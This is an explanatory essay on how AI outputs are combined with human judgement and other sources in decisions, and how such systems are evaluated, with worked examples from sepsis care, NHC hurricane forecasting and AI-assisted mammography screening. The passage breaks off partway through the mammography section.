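# How AI Outputs Are Combined with Other Information in Decisions, and How the Whole Is Assessed

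## What a decision system is and how its quality can be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) now supplies risk scores, forecasts and suggested diagnoses to physicians, judges, weather forecasters, social workers and others who make serious decisions. The AI output is usually one of several sources of information that a person or a rule must combine into a single decision. The quality of that decision depends on the model, what the other sources add, how the person or rule combines them, and the conditions in which people work, so a more accurate model does not always lead to better decisions.

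A physician in an emergency department must decide whether to start treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI model has computed a high risk from the patient's electronic record. A blood test is abnormal. The patient reports two days of fever and suddenly feeling worse that morning. A colleague who examined the patient an hour ago suspects an ordinary virus. The physician can treat now or wait, and is responsible for the choice.

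### The parts of the system

A *decision system* is the people, AI models, other information sources, rules and working conditions that together produce a decision. Here it includes the two doctors, the model, the laboratory, the patient's account, any rule the hospital has for high scores, and the number of other patients waiting. The *decision maker* is the person or body that issues the final decision and is accountable for it, in this case the physician.

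When the decision maker sees the AI's suggestion and then decides, the arrangement is *AI as adviser*. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) describes it as a repeating cycle in which information arrives, the AI suggests an action that may be wrong, the person decides, and the person learns from feedback when to trust the next suggestion. This learning is less reliable than it looks. For example, a physician who treats every patient with a high score will rarely learn which of them would have recovered without treatment.

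Early medical diagnostic software asked the physician about symptoms and returned a diagnosis to follow, a design its critics called the "Greek Oracle". In *What does it mean to provide decision support*, Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020) trace the design's decline in the late 1980s and its partial return after 2000. They object that a ready-made recommendation can intrude on the physician's roles as an expert and as the person responsible. For ordinary consultations, they propose a system that gives physicians the patient data they need when they need it.

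The patient's own account matters for a different reason. If nobody has entered it in the record, it is *private information*, meaning relevant information that the decision maker has and the model does not. Such information is much of the reason for keeping a person in the decision. But whether information is private depends on the whole arrangement. For example, the account stops being private if a nurse types it into a record the model uses.

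The study of people and equipment as one "socio-technical" system goes back to research on coal mining. *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951) described how mechanised mining along a long coal face broke up the small, self-organising groups of the older method, on which both safety and productivity had depended. Trist and Bamforth concluded that an organisation has to design the technical and social sides together. A hospital could repeat the mistake on a small scale if its new sepsis alert led physicians to stop consulting colleagues, because the system would lose a source of information even though the model was as accurate as before.

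In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examines the role left to people when a machine does most of the work, with examples from process plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who typically monitors the machine and takes over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, and even a motivated person can effectively monitor a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge also cites an experiment in which computer aid made the whole system perform worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

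Bainbridge argues that if a computer makes a decision because human judgement is not good enough, the human monitor has no good standard for overruling it and therefore has "an impossible task". The argument is strongest when the person and the machine work from the same data. But a physician who has heard something from the patient that the model lacks can question the model's score without redoing the computation.

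### Four aggregation rules, and an early test of two of them

An *aggregation rule* is the way a system turns several sources into one decision. With personal judgement, the physician weighs the four sources mentally and decides. A fixed protocol sets the steps in advance, such as treating the patient if the score exceeds a threshold and the blood test is abnormal. Clinical guidelines often take this form, as in the flowchart for treating type 2 diabetes that Richard and colleagues reproduce. A formula gives each source a number and computes a total or a probability.

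With independent votes, the physician, the colleague and the model each reach an answer without seeing the others', and a rule such as a majority then determines the decision. Fischer (2024), in *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems*, mentions a version with only people, in which two radiologists assess the same mammogram. The arrangement is called *independent aggregation* when one of the voters is an AI.

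Real systems chain these rules. A formula produces the sepsis score, and the physician then adds their own judgement. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that when several people and tools are involved, the result depends on who takes part, in what order, and how the system combines the intermediate answers. For example, if a colleague sees the AI score before giving an opinion, that opinion is no longer independent of the score.

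The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared personal judgement with formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. According to extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were, and in all but one the statistical prediction was about as accurate as the clinician's or better. The formulas were often crude. In 1928, for example, the sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each of some 3,000 Illinois parolees, such as age, type of offence and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. The tally's predictions of success on parole were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists also left some cases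 undecided, which the tally could not do.

Four decades later, Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). The formula was more accurate in 64, the two methods were roughly equal in 64, and the clinician was more accurate in 8. A difference counted only if it was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more, so extra information was evidently not enough to make them more accurate than the formula.

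Part of the trouble seems to be how people combine information, even when they are useful sources of it. In one study from Meehl's book, skilled readers of case interviews rated specific features of each case, and a rough index built from their ratings correlated 0.52 with the later result in a new sample of 47. The same readers' overall predictions from the same interviews had no validity.

Another study in the book, by Melton, is closer to today's question because some counsellors saw the formula's prediction before making their own. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students. Those who knew the formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the result was of borderline statistical significance. The statistical table did help counsellors who were weak predictors, and those who could consult it did as well as the good predictors.

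This is strong evidence about combining recorded facts, but weaker evidence about cases where the deciding fact is not in any data set. Nearly all the studies Meehl reviewed in 1954 concerned success in training, reoffending or recovery from a major psychosis, and he wanted further research to establish where each method works better.

### Why overlap between sources matters

A worked example shows what a good aggregation rule has to get right. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients like the one above have sepsis, a base rate of 10%, and that the AI flags half of the patients with sepsis and a tenth of those without it. Its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it catches, is 50%, and its *specificity*, the share of non-cases it correctly clears, is 90%. A flag is five times as likely in a patient with sepsis as in one without (50% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of sepsis by 5.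 Assume the blood test has the same sensitivity and specificity.

The odds start at 1 to 9. After one positive signal they are 5 to 9, a probability of 5/14, or about 36%. If the second signal is independent of the first, the odds rise to 25 to 9, a probability of 25/34, or about 74%:

posterior odds = prior odds × 5 × 5 = 25/9

Counting patients gives the same answer. The AI flags 50 patients with sepsis and 90 without. An independent blood test is then positive for 25 of the 50 and 9 of the 90, so 25 of the 34 patients flagged by both have sepsis. "Independent" here means that among patients with sepsis, and separately among patients without it, one result doesn't help predict the other.

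Now suppose that the blood result is one of the model's inputs and that the high score only reflects that result. The score then adds no new information, and the probability stays at 36%. A physician who counts both as separate evidence will estimate 74%. If treatment makes sense above 50%, the double-counting changes the decision, even though the model and the laboratory both worked correctly.

The gap is wider for a rarer disease. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) assumes a prevalence of 0.1% and a physician and an AI that each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of non-cases. One positive flag gives a 6.5% probability of disease, and two independent flags give 83.1%. The two sources together are very useful for deciding on treatment, although neither is of much use alone.

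Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If a model draws on ten equally informative cues and the physician knows six of them, the overlap is 0.6. They then split the effect of AI assistance into two parts, an identity that holds for squared error and similar measures of loss:

reduction in the person's loss = value of the AI's additional information − penalty for combining it badly

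The first term is what a perfect user would gain from the AI on top of what the user already knew. The second term, the penalty, can be larger than the first, and then the assistance does harm. One source of the penalty is *correlation neglect*, which means treating overlapping signals as if they were independent. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found in experiments that many people do this, though to different degrees.

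In the model of Amin and colleagues, a person who neglects correlation still benefits from the AI when overlap is low. At intermediate overlap, only a strong AI helps, and a weak one makes the person's decisions worse. At high overlap, the best arrangement is for either the person or the AI to decide alone. These theoretical results assume that people never learn to discount evidence they have already counted. The practical consequence follows even without the full model. If a developer raises an AI's accuracy by improving its use of evidence that physicians already have, a test of the AI alone will show the improvement, but the physicians will gain almost nothing.

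### Four levels of measurement

An evaluator can measure quality at four levels. The *model's accuracy* is how well the sepsis score matches patients' true conditions, and it can be measured without involving a physician. The *decision's accuracy* is how well the physician's final choices match those conditions. A *process measure* assesses how well people made or recorded the decision, for example through an expert's rating of the diagnosis. Medical studies also use the term for steps of care, such as the time until antibiotics are given. An *outcome measure* records what happened afterwards to the people affected, such as whether they survived.

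Even the decision's accuracy can't be measured with one number. In the worked example with two independent signals, if the physician treats whenever either signal is positive, sensitivity is 75% and specificity is 81%. If the physician treats only when both are positive, sensitivity is 25% and specificity is 99%. The stricter rule makes fewer total errors, 84 per 1,000 patients against 196, but it misses 75 of the 100 patients with sepsis. Which rule is better depends on how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary treatment, and an overall error rate doesn't reflect that difference.

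In 1991, Fryback and Thornbury proposed a finer scale for radiology, with six levels that run from technical feasibility to costs and benefits for society. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) applied it to research on 173 AI products that were on the European market in March 2023. Of the 421 papers in its newer set, 57% tested the software's stand-alone accuracy. Only about 24% looked at any higher level, such as what radiologists did with the software, how treatment changed or how patients fared. That share had hardly changed since 2020, even as the number of papers grew.

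Good results at one level give limited assurance about the next. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found only nine studies that compared an AI system in live clinical use with care without it. Process measures improved consistently. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of them had not assigned patients at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the effect. In one randomised comparison of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, an AI warning with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in that group also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. Taj and colleagues suspect that where an alert is sent and what people do about it matter as much as the model's accuracy. The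 sepsis trial, for example, tested the model and the pharmacist's message together.

People ultimately care about outcomes, but outcomes are hard to measure. They can take years to appear. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on measuring AI performance in medical imaging, notes this about cancers that emerge between two rounds of screening. Outcomes also depend on what happens after the decision, so a patient may die after a sound choice or recover after a poor one. Sometimes the outcome can be observed only for some decisions. For example, a court can observe reoffending only among people it released. This is known as the problem of *selective labels*.

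### Comparing the person, the AI and the two together

Write E(person), E(AI) and E(together) for the error rates of the person alone, the AI alone and the person with the AI, all on the same cases. *Augmentation* means that the person does better with the AI than without it:

E(together) < E(person)

*Complementarity*, which some papers call synergy, means that the person with the AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone:

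E(together) < the smaller of E(person) and E(AI)

The table applies the two definitions to four invented hospitals, with errors per 100 patients.

| Hospital | Physician alone | AI alone | Physician with AI | Augmentation | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 9 | yes | yes |
| B | 20 | 12 | 15 | yes | no |
| C | 20 | 12 | 23 | no | no |
| D | 45 | 42 | 40 | yes | yes |

Hospital B shows augmentation without complementarity. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the same result on average across pooled experiments. Researchers who never test the AI alone cannot tell Hospital B from Hospital A, because the physician improved in both. The distinction matters only when the AI alone makes fewer errors than the physician alone, since otherwise the two inequalities are the same.

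Complementarity does occur. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's help scored 0.534 on average (higher is better), about 10% above the 0.484 for the better of person and AI alone. Both the "person alone" and the language model already had recommendations from a conventional optimisation program. Experimenters choose what counts as "alone", and that choice can determine whether a system shows complementarity.

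A system can achieve complementarity and still make more errors than one that does not. Hospital D achieves it with 40 errors per 100 patients, while Hospital B fails to with 15. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) raise this objection and several others in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. Complementarity can be known only once the true answers are in, so a physician cannot use it to decide whether to follow the advice about the next patient. An average gain can hide a loss for one group of patients. The measure also ignores the time and effort the gain required. The three authors would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, which seems reasonable.

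The errors at Hospital B are also of two kinds, which the totals don't separate. The AI is wrong about 12 patients and right about 88. Suppose that the physician accepts 8 of the 12 wrong suggestions, which is *overreliance*, and rejects 7 of the 88 right ones, which is *underreliance*. Since the only choices are to treat or to wait, the physician makes 8 + 7 = 15 errors. Equivalently, the physician corrects 4 of the AI's 12 errors and introduces 7 new ones, which gives 12 − 4 + 7 = 15. To beat the AI, a physician has to correct more errors than he or she introduces. Rejecting advice more often will not achieve that unless most of the rejected suggestions are wrong, and for that the physician needs some sign of when the AI is wrong, such as a symptom that the patient mentioned but nobody wrote down.

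## Hurricane forecasting, where one official forecast is made from many models

Unlike many physicians, a hurricane forecaster finds out within days whether the forecast was right. The forecast also doesn't affect the storm's path, so evaluators can score every forecast and avoid the problem of selective labels. Few other settings show so clearly what each source contributes and what people add by combining them.

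The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues official forecasts for *tropical cyclones*, a term that covers hurricanes and weaker tropical storms, in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Each forecast gives the storm's future positions (its *track*) and its maximum sustained wind speed (its *intensity*). The forecasters on duty decide the forecast by combining several sources using their own judgement, and some of those sources are themselves combinations produced by a formula.

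### The six-hour cycle

A new forecast cycle begins at 0000, 0600, 1200 and 1800 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) each day, and NHC publishes the forecast three hours later. In *Forecast Verification Report* (2026), Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues describe the cycle and score the 2025 forecasts.

Forecasters first estimate the storm's current position and strength. For Hurricane Isaias on 8 October 2026, they estimated a wind speed of 70 knots (about 80 mph) using measurements from an instrument dropped into the storm and from an aircraft's radar (National Hurricane Center, *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7*, 2026). Forecasters then compare the models' forecasts and choose a position and wind speed for each of eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead.

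The models work in different ways. Dynamical models solve the physical equations that govern the atmosphere. Statistical models base their forecasts on how similar past storms behaved, and some also use predictors from a dynamical model. AI models, which NHC first used in real-time operations in 2025, start from the current state of the atmosphere and apply patterns learned from past weather.

The most important AI model here is WeatherNext, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. DeepMind trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). WeatherNext produces an *ensemble*, a set of many forecasts that together represent the uncertainty. The ensemble had 50 forecasts in 2025 and has 1,000 in 2026. NHC's comparisons use the average of these forecasts,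 called the ensemble mean.

In the 1200 cycle, the new run of the main American global model, the GFS, is ready at about 1600, an hour after the official forecast has gone out. NHC calls such a model *late*, and a model that is ready in time *early*. To use a late model, NHC takes its previous run, from 0600, and adjusts it. A program smooths the old forecast and shifts it to match the storm's position and wind speed observed at 1200. If the old run put the storm's 1200 position 15 nautical miles (28 km) too far west, the program moves that point east and shifts the later points of the track too. NHC will adjust a run that is up to 12 hours old. Its comparisons cover early models and these adjusted versions, and leave out forecasts that arrived too late to use.

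*Consensus aids* combine the forecasts of several models, most simply by averaging them. If one model puts the storm 40 miles too far left and another puts it 30 miles too far right, their average is 5 miles off. But averaging can't remove an error that all the models share.

A corrected consensus also uses each model's past errors. NHC's main one is the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), named after the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program. It gives the models different weights according to past performance and tries to remove their usual biases. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Three models put the storm 100, 40 and 10 nautical miles east of some reference point, so the plain average is 50. In the past, the first model's forecasts were typically 40 miles too far east, the second's had no bias, and the third's were 10 miles too far west. The corrected positions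 are therefore 60, 40 and 20. If past accuracy justifies weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the corrected consensus is:

0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 34

The correction helps only if past errors are a good guide to future ones. In the Atlantic in 2025, HCCA had smaller track errors than TVCA, a plain average, at every lead time (the number of hours ahead). But over 2023–25, TVCA was slightly better at the longer lead times.

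The forecaster makes the final decision and usually stays close to the aids that have done well. In August 2026, for instance, the National Hurricane Center placed its new track for Iselle, a weakening Pacific storm, between HCCA and DeepMind's ensemble mean.

### Skill, and the choice of baseline

After the season NHC compares each forecast with the *best track*, its own smoothed reconstruction of where each storm went and how strong it was. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position. A raw error is hard to interpret, though, because some years' storms are easier to predict than others. NHC therefore also calculates *skill*, the percentage improvement over a simple baseline:

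skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For 48-hour forecasts in the 2025 Atlantic season, the official track error averaged 53.4 nautical miles and the baseline error averaged 190.6. The skill was therefore 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72.0%.

The baseline for track is CLIPER5, short for climatology and persistence. It uses what storms have typically done and how this one is moving, but no information about the current atmosphere. Its error is a rough measure of how difficult the storms were to forecast. In 2025, the official 48-hour intensity error was 13.7 knots, 37% above the average for the previous five years. The equivalent baseline error for intensity was 40% above its own average, which suggests that the storms were harder to forecast than usual. Skill relative to the baseline rose slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%.

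Critics argue that these baselines don't measure difficulty well and that a consensus of models would be a better standard, particularly for judging the forecasters. In reply, Cangialosi and colleagues cite an unpublished NHC study of 1990–2009, in which differences in CLIPER5's yearly errors explained 67% of the variance in official track errors at 24 hours, 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. They conclude that the baseline is adequate for a whole season but less useful for a single storm.

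The two sides seem to be interested in different questions. CLIPER5 is a reasonable baseline for judging whether forecasting has improved since 1990, but the critics have the better case if the question is what forecasters add to the models. The choice of baseline greatly changes the result. In the 135 forecasts at 48 hours for which NHC could compare all the main models, the official error was 49.2 nautical miles. That is a skill of 74% against CLIPER5, 18% against the plain average TVCA, 6% against HCCA and minus 19% against DeepMind's ensemble mean.

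### The 2025 season

NHC issued 240 forecasts for Atlantic storms in 2025. The mean track error rose from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at 120 hours, and was below the five-year average at every lead time. The table gives errors only for the forecasts where Cangialosi and colleagues could compare all the models. It leaves out the season's first two storms because DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available.

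| Hours ahead | Official forecast | DeepMind ensemble mean | HCCA | Plain average (TVCA) | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 193 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 36.2 | 170 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 135 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 103 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 139.6 | 78 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 189.7 | 59 |

*Mean Atlantic track error in nautical miles, 2025.*

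The official forecast was more accurate than the consensus aids except at 120 hours, where HCCA did better. So the forecasters improved on the formulas, unlike most of the clinicians in Meehl's and Grove's reviews. But they did worse than DeepMind's model, which was one of their inputs. The verification report calls the model's advantage from 12 to 72 hours slight. That is fair at 12 hours, but from 24 to 72 hours the model's errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the official ones.

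As the previous section defines the terms, the official track forecast did not show complementarity at these lead times, because the AI alone did better than forecasters who had the AI. It is harder to say whether the forecast showed augmentation, since NHC doesn't make a second official forecast without the AI. The forecasters were also still learning how far to trust the model.

In the eastern Pacific, by contrast, official and DeepMind errors were almost the same up to 36 hours. After that DeepMind's were smaller, by 27% at 96 hours and 22% at 120. The averages at the longest lead times come from only 49 to 66 forecasts, many of them made six hours apart for the same storm, so a few storms can change them a lot.

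Accuracy was closer for intensity forecasts. In the Atlantic, the official forecast beat every model at 12 and 96 hours and was about as accurate as DeepMind's model at the other lead times. In the eastern Pacific, it beat DeepMind's model at every lead time.

The 2025 track results contradict a claim by Wallace Hogsett, then NHC's science and operations officer. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, he described the official forecast as "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast". That holds for the established models in NHC's three-year Atlantic comparison, but DeepMind's model is too new to have a full record in it.

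### A second season, and Hurricane Isaias

The gap widened in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, by 6 September, DeepMind's track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were smaller than the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. The data were compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. DeepMind's intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were better than both. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind was still ahead on track in Franklin's figures from mid-October.

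All of these 2026 figures are preliminary. NHC did not publish its full verification of 2025 until March 2026. Most of the evidence will come from the Pacific. *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), from NHC's parent agency, NOAA, reports 10 named storms and one hurricane in the Atlantic. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes in the eastern Pacific.

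Isaias, the one Atlantic hurricane, threatened the US Gulf coast in October. The physics-based models tended to show a slower, weaker storm coming ashore towards Louisiana or Mississippi. The AI models showed it moving faster and further east, towards Alabama or the Florida panhandle. On the morning of 7 October the National Hurricane Center (NHC) moved its forecast track east, though not as far east as either DeepMind's ensemble mean or HCCA, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). By early on 8 October its forecasters were leaning towards those two aids, which NHC called "our best performing track guidance this year".

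Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on the evening of 9 October with winds of 105 mph. Lowry describes an analysis by the weather company HurriLab, which found that three days ahead, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest on location. The main American and European physics-based ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, an error that could leave people thinking they had another day to evacuate. However, NHC's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind did, according to NHC's director, Michael Brennan, in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

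### Was the winner picked with hindsight?

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still argue that a blend hasn't failed just because one model beat it over the season. When a dozen models are compared, one of them has to come first, and luck will be part of the reason. The best model is easy to name after the season, but a forecaster in June doesn't know which one it will be, so a blend is the sensible choice.

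For 2025 alone, I think the objection is strong, although people noticed DeepMind's lead before the season ended. That August, WPLG Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reported that DeepMind's model had the best track and intensity forecasts for Erin over the first three days.

The second season weakens the objection considerably. Forecasters entered 2026 knowing which model had won, and it won again. If the twelve models and aids in NHC's 2025 Atlantic track comparison were equally good and luck alone decided the order, the previous winner would have had a 1 in 12 chance of repeating. That figure is rough, because the models share data and the list changes between years. But DeepMind's model also led in two oceans in 2025, and in Google DeepMind's tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day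 forecasts.

The 30% figure depends more on hindsight than the finding that DeepMind was ahead does, because it comes from whichever lead time had the largest gap. In the Atlantic in 2025, five days was the only lead time in the table at which the official forecast beat DeepMind, but in the eastern Pacific DeepMind already had a 22% advantage at five days. A season with most of its storms in the Pacific would probably produce a large five-day gap, which may shrink when the Atlantic is busy again.

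Several of the people who scored DeepMind's model are also co-authors of its paper on the model, including Franklin, Hogsett and the two lead authors of the verification report. Hogsett also founded HurriLab after leaving NHC. These ties would be a more serious concern if the measure were an expert's rating, but a track error is a distance between two points, and anyone with the archived forecasts can recalculate it.

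### Why forecasters give up some accuracy for consistency

Track error measures each forecast on its own, but people use forecasts in sequence. A county that starts an evacuation on Monday morning can't easily undo it on Monday afternoon. *Consistency*, meaning how little the forecast changes from one cycle to the next, therefore matters too, and NHC measures it separately.

Consider four successive forecasts of where a storm will come ashore, given as miles east of the place where it eventually does. (The numbers are invented.)

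| | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Forecast 3 | Forecast 4 | Mean error | Mean change between forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40 east | 20 west | 30 east | 10 west | 25 | 50 |
| Forecaster | 40 east | 30 east | 30 east | 20 east | 30 | about 7 |

The model is more accurate on average, but a mayor who followed it would have changed plans three times. Forecasters try to avoid such changes by adjusting the official forecast gradually until they are confident that a shift in the models is a trend. Lowry writes that NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to do so. Lowry's example is Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the westernmost Hawaiian islands in September 2026. DeepMind's track errors for the storm were much smaller than anyone else's, including NHC's, but its early forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones.

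A forecast can be more consistent without being less accurate. In the Atlantic over 2023–25, the official forecast for around four and five days ahead was more accurate and more consistent than HCCA and the leading global models. It was about as accurate as the plain average, TVCA, and more consistent.

Adjusting the track gradually delays warnings when the shift is real. A forecaster who moves the track only 20 miles east today, expecting to move it another 50 tomorrow, is not publishing his or her best estimate, and people on the eastern side get their warning late. The official track for Isaias on 7 October was east of the previous one but not as far east as the two most trusted aids. That is consistent with gradual adjustment, although the forecasters may have had other reasons for stopping there. I would be more comfortable with the practice if NHC published how much accuracy it loses,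 for example by also scoring the forecast it would have issued without regard to the previous one.

### What forecasters add on rapid intensification

*Rapid intensification* is an increase of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum wind within 24 hours. A town that prepared for the weaker storm may not be ready for the stronger one. Rapid intensification is uncommon, and even in 2025, when the Atlantic had an unusually large share of cases, they made up only about 10% of forecasts. A forecaster who never predicted it that year would have been right about 90% of the time but would have missed every case.

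NHC therefore uses the *critical success index*, which ignores the easy cases where nothing was forecast and nothing happened:

critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

If there are 10 episodes of rapid intensification and a forecaster predicts 4 of them, with 2 false alarms, the index is 4 / (4 + 6 + 2), or 0.33. A forecaster who never predicts rapid intensification gets zero. For storms that intensified rapidly in 2023–25, official forecasts predicted more of the episodes and had a higher index than the models NHC compared them with, in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific.

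Part of the explanation may be that averaging hides extremes. Suppose that 30% of an ensemble's members predict that a storm will strengthen by 50 knots and the other 70% predict 10 knots. The mean is 22 knots, which is below the threshold and matches no member's prediction. A forecaster can use the aircraft data to judge that this storm will strengthen as the 30% predict. Those data can also be newer than anything in the models. For instance, NHC upgraded Isaias to a hurricane between scheduled forecasts because of an aircraft measurement taken just after an advisory. For at least a few hours, the forecaster has private information in the sense of the previous section.

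In 2025 NHC badly underestimated how much Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it hit southern Mexico. It is unclear how far the forecasters' advantage extends to DeepMind's model, which they have had in real time only since 2025. Google DeepMind says the model helped NHC predict the rapid intensification of Hurricane Melissa before it struck Jamaica that October, so some of the forecasters' success that year may have been partly due to the model.

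### What to do when one input beats the blend

The obvious response is to publish DeepMind's track and stop blending. But a less accurate source can still improve a more accurate one if it tends to be wrong in different ways. Let *a* be the typical error of the better forecast, *b* that of the worse one, and *r* the correlation between their errors. If neither forecast is biased, a standard result in statistics is that giving some weight to the worse forecast helps whenever:

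r < a / b

At 48 hours in the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's average error was 41.4 nautical miles and HCCA's was 52.5. If we treat these averages as typical errors, the ratio of DeepMind's error to HCCA's (a / b) is 0.79. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the best mixture would give HCCA a weight of about 27% and reduce the error to about 39 nautical miles. If the correlation were 0.9, the best mixture would give HCCA no weight, and averaging the two equally would raise the error to about 46 nautical miles. NHC could estimate the actual correlation from its archive.

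The National Weather Service interview describes AI and physics-based models as "highly complementary" because they make different types of errors, which is some reason to expect that combining them helps. But adding a different forecast doesn't always improve the result. For Isaias, the physics-based forecasts differed from DeepMind's, and giving them any weight would have moved the track in the wrong direction. Agreement can mislead too, because a consensus aid that includes DeepMind's forecast is not independent evidence for it.

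Forecasters should still blend models, but give the leading one much more weight than an equal average would. NHC has been moving in this direction, and NOAA lists consensus techniques that use AI among its next steps for 2026. The weights should also differ between track and intensity. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks well but, as Lowry notes, did worse on intensity than a simple climatological baseline. In 2026, HCCA led on intensity.

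Combining the models is harder because the leading one keeps changing. DeepMind put an updated version into operation in October 2025, and by September 2026 an experimental successor was also running. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that the successor's track and intensity errors are slightly but consistently smaller, but that its ensembles tend to be more "under-spread" on intensity, meaning that the members' forecasts are closer together than their accuracy justifies. Weights based on the old version's errors may therefore not suit the new one. Developers can rerun a new version on past storms, but results for storms from the training period overstate its skill, which leaves only a few recent seasons for a fair test.

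How much freedom forecasters should have to depart from the blend remains unsettled. On track, two seasons of results suggest that departures from DeepMind's forecast have lost more accuracy than they gained, though forecasters accepted some of that loss deliberately to keep the forecast consistent. On rapid intensification, the forecasters' record justifies more freedom. NHC could separate these effects with little effort by saving the forecast from a fixed weighted blend in every cycle and scoring it alongside the official one. This is essentially the baseline critics have asked for, and it would give each forecaster a running record of when departing from the blend was worth it.

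## Breast cancer screening, where a fixed rule combines AI and radiologists

Unlike a hurricane forecaster, a radiologist who clears a *mammogram*, an X-ray image of the breast, may wait two years to learn whether the woman had cancer. Screening programmes in Sweden and Germany find roughly 5 to 7 cancers per 1,000 women, so most of the hundreds of images a radiologist may read each week show no cancer.

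Many programmes guard against missed cancers by *double reading*, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany they read independently, and if either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist. If the suspicion remains, the programme *recalls* the woman for further tests. Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time. Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a fixed rule that uses an AI score to decide which mammograms get a second reader. The results were better than expected from experience with an earlier generation of software.

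### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether each mark matters. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. Few radiologists used it until 2002, when Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay more for it. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Early laboratory tests had been encouraging, but they tested the software alone, measuring how often it marked cancers on selected images.

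*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that American radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 they read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. With CAD they found more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience with it doesn't explain the result.

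Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because it covers a subgroup and the mammograms were not randomly assigned. They also note that, on the most optimistic view, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to pick out that one mark from 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

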